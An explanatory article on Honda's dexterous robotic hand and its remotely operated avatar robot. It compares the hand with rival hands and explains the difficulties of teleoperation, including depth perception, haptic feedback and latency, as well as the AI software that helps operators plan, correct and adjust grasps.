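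These tasks are good tests because they are difficult in different ways. Threading a needle takes almost no force, but the thread is limp and an error of a millimetre is enough to miss the eye. The fingers must keep a tiny screw turning while repeatedly letting go and taking hold again, and if it goes in at an angle, it can damage the screw thread. With scissors, the hand has to open the blades as well as close them, and often has to press them sideways against each other for a clean cut. An ordinary two-jawed gripper would struggle with scissors made for people.

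The four jobs are still demonstrations. humanoid.guide's *Tokyo Humanoids Summit showcases dexterity, delivery robots* says that threading a needle is a familiar claim at robotics events, though it accepts that fine contact and repeatability do hold humanoids back. Honda has published no success rates for any of the jobs, and a short film can't show whether the hand threads a needle every time or once in twenty attempts. Honda also doesn't say how many attempts the jobs took or how long each one lasted. Alongside the demonstrations, it doesn't specify whether an operator was controlling the hand or software was running a prepared movement.

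The performance figures come from Honda too. Honda says on its page about the earlier hand that it made all the measurements itself, and it names no outside tester for the new hand. This is normal for a product under development, and most of Honda's rivals do the same.

### How does it compare with other hands?

Honda claims in its slogan that the new hand is the only one to achieve dexterity, power and durability at human scale, which other companies would dispute. In December 2025, Sharpa (2025), an AI robotics company, announced mass production of what it called the world's most advanced human-sized robotic hand. Several more hands appeared in 2026.

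Boston Dynamics gave its Atlas humanoid a new hand with a thumb and three fingers, the same number as Honda's. Fakti.bg's *Boston Dynamics humanoid robot gets four-fingered hands* reports that the company tested people with their ring and little fingers stuck together and found that they were no less dexterous, which supports Honda's decision to leave out the little finger. Mynet's *Boston Dynamics, Atlas'ın yeni ellerini tanıttı* reports that the Atlas hand is somewhat larger than a typical human one. It also says that Atlas moved two golf balls around in one hand autonomously, but had an operator's help to use a drill. Honda could easily state in its own films how its robot was controlled.

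The robot company 1X built a hand for its household humanoid NEO that uses artificial tendons, so wires or similar parts are still in use. By contrast, the HX5-D20 hand from the Korean company Robotis has a tiny motor in every joint and no tendons (ZDNet Korea, *로보티즈, 로봇 핸드·핑거 액추에이터 출시*, 2026). It also gauges its grip from changes in motor current, so friction in its gears should matter a good deal.

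The makers' figures, as these reports give them, are difficult to line up:

| Hand | Degrees of freedom | Strength | Touch sensing | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda, new hand | 16 | 50 N at a fingertip for up to 150 seconds | Six-axis sensors in the fingertips; 288 tactile channels | More than 450,000 cycles |
| Boston Dynamics, Atlas | 13 | Loads of up to 45 kg | Pressure sensors on fingers and palm | Enclosed actuators; no cycle count |
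| 1X, NEO | 25 | No figure | Slip detection | Works when wet; no cycle count |
| Robotis, HX5-D20 | A motor in every joint | No figure | Fingertip sensors; motor current | No cycle count |

Honda's hand compares well on durability, mainly because it is the only one of the four with a durability figure. It has fewer degrees of freedom than 1X's hand and more than Boston Dynamics'. The strength figures, 45 kilograms for Atlas and 5 for Honda, probably measure different things. A hand that hooks its fingers around a handle can carry far more than it can pinch, because the structure of the fingers takes most of the load and the motors only have to stop them from opening.

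The table doesn't list prices or failure rates, which a customer would want to know when choosing between these hands. *Robot hands get cheaper, but factories still want proof* (Wang, 2026) reports that prices are falling as Chinese suppliers compete, but that developers have yet to prove that hands with several fingers can do industrial work reliably and at a competitive cost. Even a hand that succeeded 99 times out of 100 would fail about 29 times in an eight-hour shift if it made one grasp every ten seconds.

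## Why is it hard to handle objects from a distance?

Even an excellent robotic hand depends on what its operator can see and feel. Honda says a remote operator can get the hand into roughly the right shape, but has trouble judging distance from a camera image and cannot feel what the fingers are touching. Distance also adds delay.

The ANA Avatar XPRIZE, a competition that ended in 2022, is a good record of how newcomers cope with these difficulties. The airline All Nippon Airways sponsored it, and teams competed for $10 million by building avatar robots for other people to operate. Seventeen teams reached the final in Long Beach, California, where judges operated the robots after 45 minutes of training and had 25 minutes to complete ten tasks in a fixed order.

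The first tasks in the ANA Avatar XPRIZE competition needed little more than driving, talking and working a switch. Later, operators had to find a heavy canister among empty ones, undo a bolt with a power drill, and pick out a rough stone by touch while a curtain blocked their view. *The $10 Million ANA Avatar XPRIZE Competition Advanced Immersive Telepresence Systems* (Behnke, Adams and Locke, 2023) gives completion rates for the 12 best teams. Operators got the canister into its slot in 71 per cent of runs, completed the drill task in 42 per cent and retrieved the stone in 25 per cent. Some runs ended before the later tasks, but even when operators attempted them, only 67 per cent of attempts succeeded with the drill and 60 per cent with the stone.

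Four teams finished the course. The winner, NimbRo from the University of Bonn, took 5 minutes 50 seconds, and the fourth took 24 minutes 47 seconds. NimbRo averaged 35 seconds a task, which Behnke and colleagues consider not much slower than a person doing the tasks directly, though Behnke also works at Bonn. Every team had the same time to train its operator, so the equipment probably explains much of the fourfold difference in speed.

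### Judging depth through a camera

A single camera cannot distinguish a small object nearby from one twice as large and twice as far away. Someone in the room can tell them apart because each eye has a slightly different view and nearby things shift more than distant ones when the head moves. An operator with one fixed camera loses both cues and has to rely on shadows, familiar sizes and which objects block others from view.

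A head-mounted display can restore the first cue by showing each eye the picture from its own camera. The result is still less precise than it feels. If the cameras are a distance *b* apart and the object is a distance *Z* away, an error *δ* in the angle between the two views produces a depth error of about

*ΔZ* = *Z*²*δ* / *b*.

If the cameras are 6.5 centimetres apart, like human eyes, and each picture spreads 90 degrees over 2,000 pixels, one pixel covers about 0.0008 radians. An error of one pixel then misplaces an object by 4 millimetres at a distance of 60 centimetres, and by 5 centimetres at 2 metres. People can detect differences somewhat smaller than a pixel, but blur and video compression reduce their precision. An error of 4 millimetres hardly matters for a bottle, but it is more than twice the width of the 1.6-millimetre screw that Honda's new hand can hold.

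*SPOT* (2026) tested how operators of a humanoid with grippers performed without stereo pictures. They took longer on both test tasks because they misjudged the gap between gripper and target and needed several tries. A narrow field of view hurt performance even more when they had to fetch several objects with two arms, because they kept losing sight of one.

The XPRIZE results are less favourable to headsets. Fourteen of the 17 finalists used one, but Hauser, Watson and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis and Perspectives on the ANA Avatar XPRIZE Competition*, found no significant link between headsets and any outcome they analysed. With so few teams, only a large effect would have shown up. But Team Northeastern came third with ordinary screens. In place of stereo vision, its robot projected laser lines that moved with the gripper, so the operator could judge depth from where the lines fell.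 Hauser and colleagues still attribute many of the handling errors at the final to poor vision, which left operators unsure where things were.

Stereo cameras on a fixed mount don't restore the second cue, the shift in view when the head moves. An operator who leans sideways to look behind a cup sees the same view as before. *CaFe-TeleVision* (2025) lists this limit, along with blind spots where objects hide one another. NimbRo solved the fixed-view problem by mounting the cameras on a robotic arm with six degrees of freedom that copied the operator's head movements, but the arm added cost and complexity.

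Moving cameras also lag behind the head, and the mismatch can make people sick. Software can instead build a three-dimensional model of the scene from coloured points and redraw it as the head turns, without waiting for the camera. Eight first-time users tried both methods for *Vision in Action* (2025). They worked slightly more slowly with the points than with stereo video, but had significantly less motion sickness, and six preferred the points.

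Honda's operator wears goggles, but Honda's introduction doesn't specify whether they show a separate picture to each eye. Honda handles depth with software that measures the distance and corrects the position of the hand.

### Vibration or force?

In the XPRIZE semifinals, the judges awarded 77 per cent of the available points for seeing and hearing the remote scene clearly, but only 54 per cent for useful feedback through touch. No part of the operator's experience scored lower than touch in the results Behnke and colleagues report.

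Haptic feedback gives the operator touch signals, and Honda uses the simplest kind, vibration in the gloves. A typical system measures how far an object dents the robot's soft fingertip and makes a small actuator on the operator's finger vibrate more strongly as the dent deepens. This tells the operator that contact has begun and roughly how hard the robot is pressing. But vibration doesn't stop the operator's fingers, which keep closing through empty air while the robot's fingers squeeze the object.

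Force feedback devices resist the operator's hand or push against it. Some gloves use brakes, which can stop a finger from closing further but cannot push it open. Other devices use motors, which can do both. The operator can then feel stiffness, which is how much more force each extra millimetre of squeeze takes. A sponge gives way gradually and a glass bottle hardly at all, so a person can tell them apart without looking.

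Keio University's three-fingered "smart hand" at CEATEC used force feedback. Its technology, Real Haptics, transmits force both ways, so the robot also reproduces the operator's force. According to ASCII.jp, the system can also record these forces, which could help AI learn a skilled worker's delicate touch. Honda's fingertip sensors could record force on the robot's side, but the operator cannot adjust a grip by feel if the glove only vibrates.

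In the 1990s, Honda built a master arm for its P2 robot that let an operator feel real resistance. It hasn't explained why the gloves only vibrate, but weight and cost are likely reasons. *ViHaTeleop* (Zhu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reports that its vibrating rings cost $1.40 each, while some systems with richer feedback cost more than $10,000.

Zhu and colleagues also tested how much vibration helps. Nine people used a robotic hand for six delicate tasks, with five attempts at each task with vibration and five without. Two of the tasks used a real robot and four a simulated one:

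| Task | Success without vibration | Success with vibration | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egg into a bowl (real) | 66.7% | 80.0% | −12.8% |
| Potato chip into a tube (real) | 46.7% | 48.9% | +5.9% |
| Peg into a hole (simulated) | 42.2% | 51.1% | −12.0% |
| Stacking three cubes (simulated) | 24.4% | 28.9% | +13.8% |
| Two fruits into a basket (simulated) | 46.7% | 57.8% | +4.4% |
| Bottle from hand to hand (simulated) | 51.1% | 66.7% | +40.2% |

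Success rose on every task with vibration, but with only nine participants, none of the differences was statistically significant on its own. The effect was clearer in participants' ratings of how well they could tell when the hand touched something, which rose on a five-point scale from 3.0 to 4.2 on the real robot and from 2.8 to 4.7 in simulation. The times cover only successful attempts, so they may have been longer with vibration partly because some attempts that would have failed quickly now succeeded slowly.

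The participants stood beside the real robot and could see the egg. A remote operator has a worse view, which probably makes touch more valuable. In *CDF-Glove* (2026), vibration feedback raised success at grasping a water bottle from 70 to 90 per cent under normal conditions, and from 10 to 50 per cent when the operator wore an eye mask and earmuffs. Operators would not work blindfolded in a real job, but a robot's fingers often hide the surfaces they are touching.

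It is less certain that stronger feedback would do much better. *Semantic Haptic Feedback Enhances Dexterous Robotic Teleoperation* (2026) reports no significant difference between vibration and air pressure against the skin in how many cubes people moved, dropped or broke. At the XPRIZE final, teams whose equipment pushed back on the operator's arm completed about three more tasks out of ten. But judges also rated these teams higher on sound and picture quality, so Hauser and colleagues suspect the equipment was partly a sign of a well-prepared team. Pollen Robotics came second with vibrating game controllers and a small motor at each elbow.

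Vibration therefore seems reasonable for picking things up and putting them down, but it is probably worse for tightening a screw, because a person knows when to stop by feeling the resistance rise.

### How much delay does distance add?

Latency, the delay before an operator sees or feels the result of an action, exists even when the robot is in the same room. Adapting the breakdown in *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), the total is

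*T* = *T*(command) + *T*(processing) + *T*(motion) + *T*(video),

where the first and last terms include the journey over the network. Processing and the robot's own slowness can easily dominate. *ExtremControl* (2026) gives estimates for ten earlier humanoid systems, made from videos that show the operator and robot together. The delays ranged from 178 milliseconds to more than 700. The system in *ExtremControl* itself got down to about 54 milliseconds, mainly by making the robot's joints follow commands more promptly.

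Distance sets a minimum that no engineer can improve on. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second and through space at about 300,000. A command has to reach the robot and a picture has to come back:

| Connection | Total path | Minimum round trip |
|---|---|---|
| 20 metres of fibre | 40 metres | 0.0002 milliseconds |
| 1,000 kilometres of fibre | 2,000 kilometres | 10 milliseconds |
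| One geostationary satellite | About 143,000 kilometres | About half a second |
| Earth to the Moon | About 769,000 kilometres | 2.6 seconds |

A geostationary satellite stays about 35,800 kilometres above one point on the equator. The command and the picture each travel up to the satellite and back down, so the signals cover that height four times.

Across the stand at CEATEC, distance added practically nothing, so any noticeable delay in the demonstration must have come from Honda's own equipment.

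Putting the robot farther from its operator would not have made the XPRIZE test much harder. The organisers originally wanted them at least 100 kilometres apart, but dropped the emphasis on distance because Wi-Fi and video would cause far more delay. A hundred kilometres of fibre adds only 1 millisecond. At the final, the teams recorded an average network delay of 1 millisecond and a worst case of 100 milliseconds. For repairs in another Japanese city, network quality should matter more than distance, but for work by satellite or on the Moon, distance alone is a serious obstacle.

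### Moving and waiting

Suppose an operator moves the robot's hand at 20 centimetres a second with a delay of a quarter of a second. The hand is 5 centimetres ahead of where it appears, so if the operator stops when the picture shows it at the cup, it has already gone 5 centimetres too far. The operator pulls back, again stops too late, and may keep moving the hand back and forth around the cup.

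One remedy is to go slowly. To keep the error below a distance *e* with a delay *τ*, the hand's speed must stay below *e*/*τ*. For an error of 5 millimetres over a satellite link with half a second of delay, that is 1 centimetre a second. The other remedy is to make a short movement, stop, and wait for the picture to catch up. A task that needs *n* such movements then takes roughly

*T* = *T*₀ + *nτ*,

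where *T*₀ is the time without delay. Twenty movements cost an extra 0.2 seconds over 1,000 kilometres of fibre, 10 seconds by satellite and 52 seconds on the Moon.

People start to adapt at fairly short communication delays. Operators driving a mobile robot slowed down and became less accurate when the delay rose from 200 to 300 milliseconds, according to *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025). The threshold could well be different for controlling a robot hand.

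In simple handling tasks, delay seems to slow operators down more than it makes them fail. In *TEAR* (Zhang, Liu and Li, 2026), operators used a small robotic arm to put objects on a plate while software repeatedly changed the connection quality. Round-trip delay varied between about 50 and 500 milliseconds, and at the worst setting no commands got through. Operators still succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts in simulation and 10 of 10 with a real arm. The real-arm attempts took 28 seconds on average. In separate tests, longer delays mainly slowed operators down, while severe loss of commands made them fail more often.

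Interruptions mattered less in this task because the objects were oranges and toy ducks, which stay where they are while the operator waits. Someone pouring a drink or catching a falling part can't stop halfway. The task was also easier because Zhang and colleagues disrupted the commands but not the video. At the XPRIZE final, the video sometimes lagged by several seconds, which Hauser and colleagues identify as a frequent cause of failure.

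Surgeons have nevertheless operated across the Atlantic with a delay of 155 milliseconds, according to *Spatiotemporal Context-dependent Personalized Movement Compensation in Delayed Telemanipulation* (2026). The paper proposes scaling the robot's movements relative to the surgeon's, adjusted for the person, the delay and the direction of reach. In tests, this improved accuracy, mostly without a reliable increase in movement time.

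### Why can delayed force feedback become unstable?

Delayed video misleads the operator, but delayed force feedback also moves the operator's hand. For example, an operator might press a robot's finger 5 millimetres into a springy object and then withdraw it, moving at 10 centimetres a second throughout. The object pushes back with 1 newton for each millimetre it is pressed in. If the feedback is delayed by 20 milliseconds, the operator feels the force from when the finger was 2 millimetres further back along its path.

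At a depth of 3 millimetres, the operator feels 1 newton on the way in and 5 on the way out, instead of 3 both times. The object seems too soft when pressed and seems to push back too hard when released. Adding up force times distance shows that the operator puts in 4.5 millijoules of energy and gets back 20.5, whereas a real spring would return no more than it received.

The device's motors supply the extra energy, which throws the hand outwards. When the operator pushes back in, the hand is thrown out again and can start to bounce harder and harder against the object. A stiffer object or a longer delay makes this worse. Engineers can add damping, which absorbs the extra energy but makes every movement feel sluggish.

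Varying delays are also a problem, because the lag between force and movement keeps changing. Computer Weekly's *Docomo, Keio University claim 5G robot teleoperation first* describes how Keio and the mobile operator NTT Docomo dealt with this on a commercial 5G network. A phone or robot normally has to request capacity from the base station before it transmits, and the wait depends on how busy the network is. Docomo reserved capacity for the robot in advance, which removed the wait.

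Good control software can also keep force feedback stable over longer delays. The system in *Robust Immersive Bilateral Teleoperation of Beyond-Human-Scale Systems with Enhanced Transparency* (2025) stayed stable with a fixed delay of 150 milliseconds and with one that varied between 0 and 150 milliseconds. Errors were larger and the work took longer with the fixed delay, probably because the varying delay was shorter on average.

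Another solution is to give the operator a local copy of the remote scene. The operator sees and feels the copy without delay, while the real robot follows. In *Visual-Haptic Model Mediated Teleoperation for Remote Ultrasound* (2025), 15 people did ultrasound scans this way, and neither their effort nor their times differed significantly when a half-second delay was added. That would be enough to compensate for the minimum delay of a satellite link. But an ultrasound probe slides over a body that mostly keeps still, and a copy of a screwdriver turning between four fingers would be much harder to keep accurate.

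Honda's gloves largely avoid this problem because they vibrate rather than push the operator's hand. Late vibration may cause an operator to squeeze too hard, but it can't set off this kind of bouncing. That is an advantage for a robot that Honda wants to use over very long distances.

### How well do people manage without AI assistance?

People can handle ordinary objects quite well from a distance. In *Design, Control, and Teleoperation of a Dexterous Robotic Hand* (2026), an operator with no touch feedback tried ten kinds of grasp, 20 times each. A grasp succeeded if the object stayed in place when the hand turned 90 degrees, and every kind succeeded at least 80 per cent of the time.

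Thin objects are much harder to pick up remotely than thick, soft ones. In a test reported in *Glovity* (2025), people wearing a commercial motion-tracking glove picked up a soft toy dog in 45 of 50 attempts, but an envelope in only 17. The average time rose from 5.3 to 18.4 seconds. The glove did not accurately locate where the thumb and fingertip met, so people had to keep adjusting their fingers. This error would have been harmless with the toy, which can be grasped almost anywhere, but it would matter more with a thin object like Honda's coin.

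Practice also makes a large difference. With the same control software, experienced operators inserted a gear correctly in 80 per cent of attempts and novices in 28 per cent, according to *DexTeleop-0* (2026). That software regulated contact force, so novices might do even worse with plain teleoperation.

Honda hopes that specialists such as doctors and maintenance engineers will use its robot, but they would start out as novices at the controls.

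## How does the AI help the operator grasp an object?

Honda's AI helps inexperienced operators by completing the grasps they begin. Honda divides the grasp into four steps. In Plan, the AI estimates which object the operator wants, such as a bottle rather than the screwdriver next to it, and what shape the hand should take. In Do, it uses 3D measurement to correct the hand's position and angle. In Check, it tests the grip, and in Adjust, it rebalances the force of the fingers.

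Honda has not published the algorithm it demonstrated. Its description gives the inputs and the result of each step, but not the calculation in between. Honda's research institutes in Germany and the United States and several universities have published methods that could do parts of the job. The avatar robot may use some or none of them.

### Copying the operator's hand

The first step is retargeting, which lets the robot copy the operator's hand even though that hand has different proportions from the robot's and one more finger than Honda's four-fingered hand. In *Dexterous Teleoperation of 20-DoF ByteDexter Hand via Human Motion Retargeting* (2025), for example, a headset tracks the operator's wrist and a glove tracks the fingers. The wrist position goes directly to the robot's arm, while software converts the finger positions into joint angles for the robot's hand.

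Researchers usually treat this conversion as an optimisation. Let *hᵢ* be the position of the operator's fingertip *i*, and *rᵢ*(*q*) the position of the robot's matching fingertip when its joints have the angles *q*. The software looks for the angles that minimise

*E*(*q*) = Σ *wᵢ* |*rᵢ*(*q*) − *s hᵢ*|² + *λ* |*q* − *q*₀|²,

without exceeding the limits of the joints. The factor *s* allows for the difference in size between the hands, and *wᵢ* sets how much each finger matters. The last term keeps the new angles close to the previous ones, *q*₀, so that the fingers don't jump.

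This works well for waving and badly for pinching. The robot can rarely put every fingertip exactly where the formula wants it. If the thumb and index finger each end up 4 millimetres from their targets, in opposite directions, they stop 8 millimetres apart and cannot hold a coin, although the hand as a whole looks right. *RAPID Hand* (2025) criticises uniform scaling of the human hand for this reason, among others, and adds a constraint that coordinates the fingers more strongly when they are about to touch. A simple version adds a term for the gap between thumb and finger:

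*w* |(*r*(thumb) − *r*(index)) − (*h*(thumb) − *h*(index))|².

When the operator's fingertips meet, this term is smallest if the robot's fingertips meet too, wherever in space that happens.

Honda seems to have worked on the same problem. Its *Publications* list of research papers on the hand includes *Relative Geometrical Constraint on Finger Motion for Dexterous Teleoperation of Multifingered Hand* by Yohei Kitahara and Manoj Bhadu (2026). The title suggests that they constrain how the fingers move relative to one another, but the list doesn't describe the constraint or include any results.

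The arm needs a calculation of its own, called inverse kinematics, which finds joint movements that bring the hand to a given place at a given angle. If *v* is the velocity the hand should have and *J* is the matrix that converts joint speeds into hand velocity, the software can choose the joint speeds *q̇* that minimise

|*J q̇* − *v*|²

while keeping every joint within its limits. This is a quadratic program, a type of problem that computers can solve many times a second. Wingo, Sathya and colleagues, in *Linear-time Differential Inverse Kinematics*, describe quadratic programming as the main approach in this field. It can still fail. Zhang and Kikuuwe (2026), in *Ensuring Viability*, point out that joint limits and collision avoidance can conflict, so that no solution satisfies both and the robot may move unpredictably.

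Honda also lists *Quadratic Programming Based Inverse Kinematics for Precise Bimanual Manipulation* by Tomohiro Chaki and Tomohiro Kawakami (2024). Kawakami works on the avatar robot's control at Honda R&D, so the paper is fairly directly connected to the project. Precision with two hands depends partly on their relative position. If one hand holds a bottle and the other unscrews the cap, both can be a centimetre too far to the left without harm, but if their relative position is off by a centimetre, the fingers miss the cap.

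### Plan: which object does the operator want?

In everyday tasks, people generally look at an object about half a second before their hand reaches it, so gaze gives the software an early clue. The direction of the hand's movement gives another.

Bayes' rule combines the clues. For each candidate object *o*, with observed gaze *g* and hand motion *m*,

*P*(*o* | *g*, *m*) = *P*(*o*) *P*(*g* | *o*) *P*(*m* | *o*) / Σ *P*(*o*′) *P*(*g* | *o*′) *P*(*m* | *o*′),

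where the sum runs over all the candidates. *P*(*o*) is the prior, the probability of the object before the operator has looked or moved. Say the bottle and the screwdriver start out equally probable. The observed gaze has a likelihood of 0.7 if the operator wants the bottle and 0.3 if the operator wants the screwdriver, and the hand motion has likelihoods of 0.6 and 0.4. The probability of the bottle is then

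(0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4) = 0.21 / 0.27 ≈ 0.78.

Neither clue is that strong alone, and the result also depends on the prior. If the operator has just put a screw in place and the screwdriver therefore starts with a probability of 0.8, the same movements give the bottle a probability of only 0.47. The formula also treats gaze and hand motion as independent evidence for a given target. In practice, an operator may glance at the screwdriver while steering the hand around it, and both clues then mislead the software at the same time.

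In *Gaze-Based Intention Estimation for Shared Autonomy in Pick-and-Place Tasks*, Fuchs and Belardinelli (2021) of Honda Research Institute Europe in Offenbach, Germany, tried to predict an operator's intention from gaze and the state of the grasp button. During the pandemic they had only four participants, including themselves, who moved a simulated gripper to pick up one of three cylinders and put it in one of three places. The software used a separate hidden Markov model for each of six intentions. These models assume that a person passes through unobserved states, such as looking at the target or checking on the gripper, and that each state produces a typical pattern of gaze. The predictions were right 78 per cent of the time when the cylinders stood in a row and 75 per cent when they formed a triangle, compared with 17 per cent for guessing.

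Fuchs and Belardinelli then replaced the six models with two, one for picking up and one for putting down, and ran them once for each candidate object or place. Accuracy rose to 88 and 90 per cent. The change also means the software doesn't need a new model every time someone puts another object on the table.

*Intention estimation from gaze and motion features for human-robot shared-control object manipulation* (2022) was a later, larger study by Belardinelli, Kondapally and colleagues at the institute in Offenbach and Honda R&D in Japan. It is the gaze study most closely connected to the avatar robot, because Honda lists it among its papers on the hand. Ten Honda researchers used virtual reality to move six cylinders, some of them partly hidden, to six coasters. To allow for error in the eye tracker, the software centred a bell curve on the point of gaze and added up how much of it fell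 on each visible object. It also predicted the path of the hand and compared it with likely paths to each object, from above or from the side.

Robohub's summary of the results, *Estimating manipulation intentions to ease teleoperation* (2022), gives an F1 score above 80 per cent for the twelve possible intentions. This score penalises both false alarms and misses. Half a second before the movement ended, the software had made a prediction for at least 70 per cent of the observations, with over 90 per cent accuracy. Adding hand motion to gaze and the grasp button improved the predictions only minimally, because people looked at their target before the path of the hand revealed it. These results are encouraging, but the participants were colleagues on a related project who knew what the study was about. The intentions of an operator who glances around while talking to somebody would be harder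 to predict.

In *Hierarchical Deep Learning for Intention Estimation of Teleoperation Manipulation in Assembly Tasks*, Cai, Patel and colleagues (2024) tried to look more than half a second ahead by estimating the whole task as well as the current action. In their study at Honda Research Institute in San Jose, California, thirteen people built six toys with two simulated robot hands, using 21 different actions. A single neural network identified the action correctly in 95.4 per cent of video frames and the toy in 98.3 per cent, compared with 92.3 and 96.8 per cent when separate networks estimated the two. The toys most often confused were two that start with the same steps.

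These averages include individual actions for which accuracy was as low as about 50 per cent. The estimates also arrived only twice a second, so an operator who suddenly reached for a different part could have a hand on it before the next estimate.

The studies by Honda's institutes cover predicting which object the operator wants in much more depth than the second half of Honda's Plan step, choosing the shape of the hand. In the two gaze studies, people closed a gripper by pressing a button, and the cylinders differed only in colour and position. Honda's hand can take the bottle around the body or by the cap, and the right choice depends on what the operator wants to do next. Cai and colleagues note that someone who wants to use an object may need a different grasp from someone who only wants to move it. In principle, the software can apply Bayes' rule to pairs of objects and grasps, with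 the bend of the operator's fingers as a third clue, but with five objects and four grasps it would have to choose among 20 possibilities instead of five.

### Do: moving the hand to the right place

Once the software has selected the bottle, it needs the bottle's position. In *Sampling-Based Grasp and Collision Prediction for Assisted Teleoperation*, Manschitz, Gueler and colleagues (2025) at Honda Research Institute Europe used two fixed cameras that measure distance as well as colour. Their software separated the objects in the pictures, turned each into a cloud of points in space and worked out its position and orientation. When the gripper came close and blocked the cameras' view of the object, the software kept using the last position it had measured. This is reasonable as long as the object doesn't move while it is hidden.

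The simplest correction is again a weighted average of the operator's position and the software's, which researchers often write as

*u* = (1 − *α*)·*u*(operator) + *α*·*u*(software).

Here *α* is the software's share of control. If the operator reaches 3 centimetres short of the bottle and *α* is 0.8, the software moves the hand forward by 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 centimetres. The remaining error is 0.6 centimetres, and the fingers can still close around the bottle from there. Good blending depends on accurate 3D measurement, because if the software's measurement is a centimetre short, the hand stops 1.4 centimetres short. The software corrects the hand's angle similarly, so a hand that is 20 degrees askew turns by 16 degrees towards the angle the software has calculated.

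Averaging the operator's steering with the software's planned route can cause a collision. If the operator steers to the left of a vase and the software has planned a route to the right, the averaged path goes through the vase.

Manschitz and colleagues therefore used constraints instead of averaging. Their software follows the operator as closely as it can without breaking constraints such as not hitting the table or the other arm. Near an object, it also requires the gripper to be in a position from which it can grasp. The operator can still move around the object and choose which side to grasp. To keep up with the operator, at roughly 25 commands a second, the software generates 1,024 small random changes to the robot's joint angles and uses neural networks to predict which of them break a constraint. It then selects the remaining change that is closest to the operator's command. If none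 remain, the robot stops.

Six people who had operated the robot before, but not with this assistance, cleared seven household objects from the middle of a table:

| Result | With assistance | Without assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Objects moved | 84 of 84 | 77 of 84 |
| Successful grasp attempts | 84 of 90 | 84 of 92 |
| Average time | 90.5 seconds | 87.6 seconds |

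The assistance made the operators more reliable and very slightly slower. It hardly changed the grasp success rate, which was 93 per cent with assistance and 91 per cent without. Of the two failed runs, one ended when the robot collided with something and the other when an operator moved an arm into a position from which it could not recover. So the benefit came mainly from preventing such collisions and arm positions. Grasps usually failed because the gripper closed off-centre and the object slipped, a problem Honda's next two steps are meant to address. The software in this experiment gave no help between grasping an object and putting it down.

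### Check: is the hand really holding the bottle?

An operator who gets no touch feedback from the robot has to check a grasp by looking. In the experiment by Fuchs and Belardinelli, people kept looking at the cylinder for about the first 30 per cent of the time they spent carrying it, to see whether the gripper had picked it up. They also kept glancing at the gripper as it moved towards the object, whereas people rarely look at their own hands. If software can confirm the grasp, the operator can look at what the next step requires instead.

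Honda combines data from the six-axis force sensors in the fingertips, the contact sensors on the hand, and the cameras. Each provides information the others miss. A camera can show that the fingers surround the bottle but not how hard they press. A contact sensor on the palm registers touch, but the hand may be touching the table instead of the bottle. The fingertip sensors measure force precisely, but only at the fingertips.

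Lifting is a good test of a grasp. A half-litre bottle of water weighs about 5 newtons. If the hand has risen a centimetre but is applying only 1 newton of upward force to the bottle, the table must still be carrying most of the weight, and the fingers are probably sliding. If the force is 5 newtons and the cameras show the bottle rising with the hand, the grasp is almost certainly sound. Software can also compare the contacts with those expected for the grasp. A grasp around the body of a bottle should produce contact on the thumb and the fingers opposite, so a lack of thumb contact is a warning even before the lift.

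Honda hasn't explained how its software weighs the three kinds of evidence, or what it does when they conflict. This matters for transparent bottles and shiny tools, which depth cameras often measure badly.

### Adjust: sharing out the force

Suppose the thumb presses on the bottle with 6 newtons, while the index finger presses back with 4 and the middle finger with 1. The net force of 1 newton starts to shift the bottle towards the fingers. Adding half a newton to each finger would stop the shift, but the index finger would still press three times as hard as the middle finger, and the bottle might twist. If the two fingers are equally far from the line of the thumb, 3 newtons each is better.

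The software can look for the contact forces *fᵢ* that minimise Σ|*fᵢ*|² while cancelling the object's weight, not turning the object, and keeping the sideways force at each finger below the limit at which the finger would slip. Minimising the squares avoids needless squeezing but tends to leave the fingers close to slipping, so an engineer would normally assume less friction than there really is.

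*Language Conditioned Multi-Finger Dexterous Manipulation Enabled by Physical Compliance and Switching* (Pan, Junge and colleagues, 2024) describes a robotic hand that gives the operator this kind of help. The hand, built at the Swiss university EPFL, has springs at the base of its fingers, and the stretch of the springs shows roughly how hard each finger is pressing. When the fingers touch something, software takes over maintaining the force, and it returns full control to the operator when contact ends. The operator doesn't have to press a button for either change.

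In the test, operators tried to pick up two boxes at once in the same hand. With boxes of 10 grams each, they succeeded in 87.5 per cent of attempts with the assistance and 75 per cent without it. With boxes of 100 grams each, they succeeded in 62.5 per cent with it and never without it. The percentages are all multiples of one eighth, so the number of attempts was probably small, but chance alone would not easily explain the fall from 75 per cent to zero without assistance. The fall also makes physical sense, because an operator can succeed with a rough guess at the force for a very light box, while a heavier one needs a firm and steady grip that is hard to judge by eye.

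Like Honda's system, *XRoboToolKit-T* (2026) uses touch to correct the grip after the operator has closed the hand. It divides this work between a tactile stabiliser and a tactile refiner, which it adds to ordinary retargeting. If Honda's software tightens a slipping grip, the vibration in the glove may be the operator's only sign of the correction.

### When the software picks the wrong object

Assistance helps only if the software selects the right object. If the screwdriver is 10 centimetres from the bottle, and the operator reaches for the screwdriver while the software has selected the bottle, an *α* of 0.8 puts the hand 8 centimetres from where the operator tried to put it. This is far worse than plain teleoperation.

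The earlier estimate of 0.78 is too low to justify such a strong correction. The software removes 2.4 centimetres of error in 78 per cent of cases, which lowers the average error across all cases by about 1.9 centimetres. In the other 22 per cent it adds 8 centimetres, which raises the average by about 1.8. The operator would gain almost nothing, and the robot would regularly reach for the wrong object.

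One option is to wait for more evidence. If the next moment of gaze and hand movement provides equally strong new evidence for the bottle, its probability rises to 0.92. The average gain is then about 2.2 centimetres and the average loss 0.6. Fuchs and Belardinelli used a probability threshold below which their software made no prediction, as did Belardinelli and colleagues. In the 2021 experiment, the software made predictions for about 77 per cent of a movement's duration. For the rest, especially at the start, an operator would have had no assistance. A higher threshold avoids more mistakes but leaves less time to help, and if it is very high, assistance arrives after the fingers have closed.

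The software can raise *α* gradually as its confidence grows and the hand gets closer to the object, so that an early mistake only slightly affects the hand's motion.

Thresholds help less when objects are close together. Most of the wrong predictions in the 2021 experiment were for a position next to the correct one, so the software would have much more trouble with a drawer full of screwdrivers than with a bottle alone on a table. An operator with a poor sense of depth also needs the most help in crowded scenes like the drawer.

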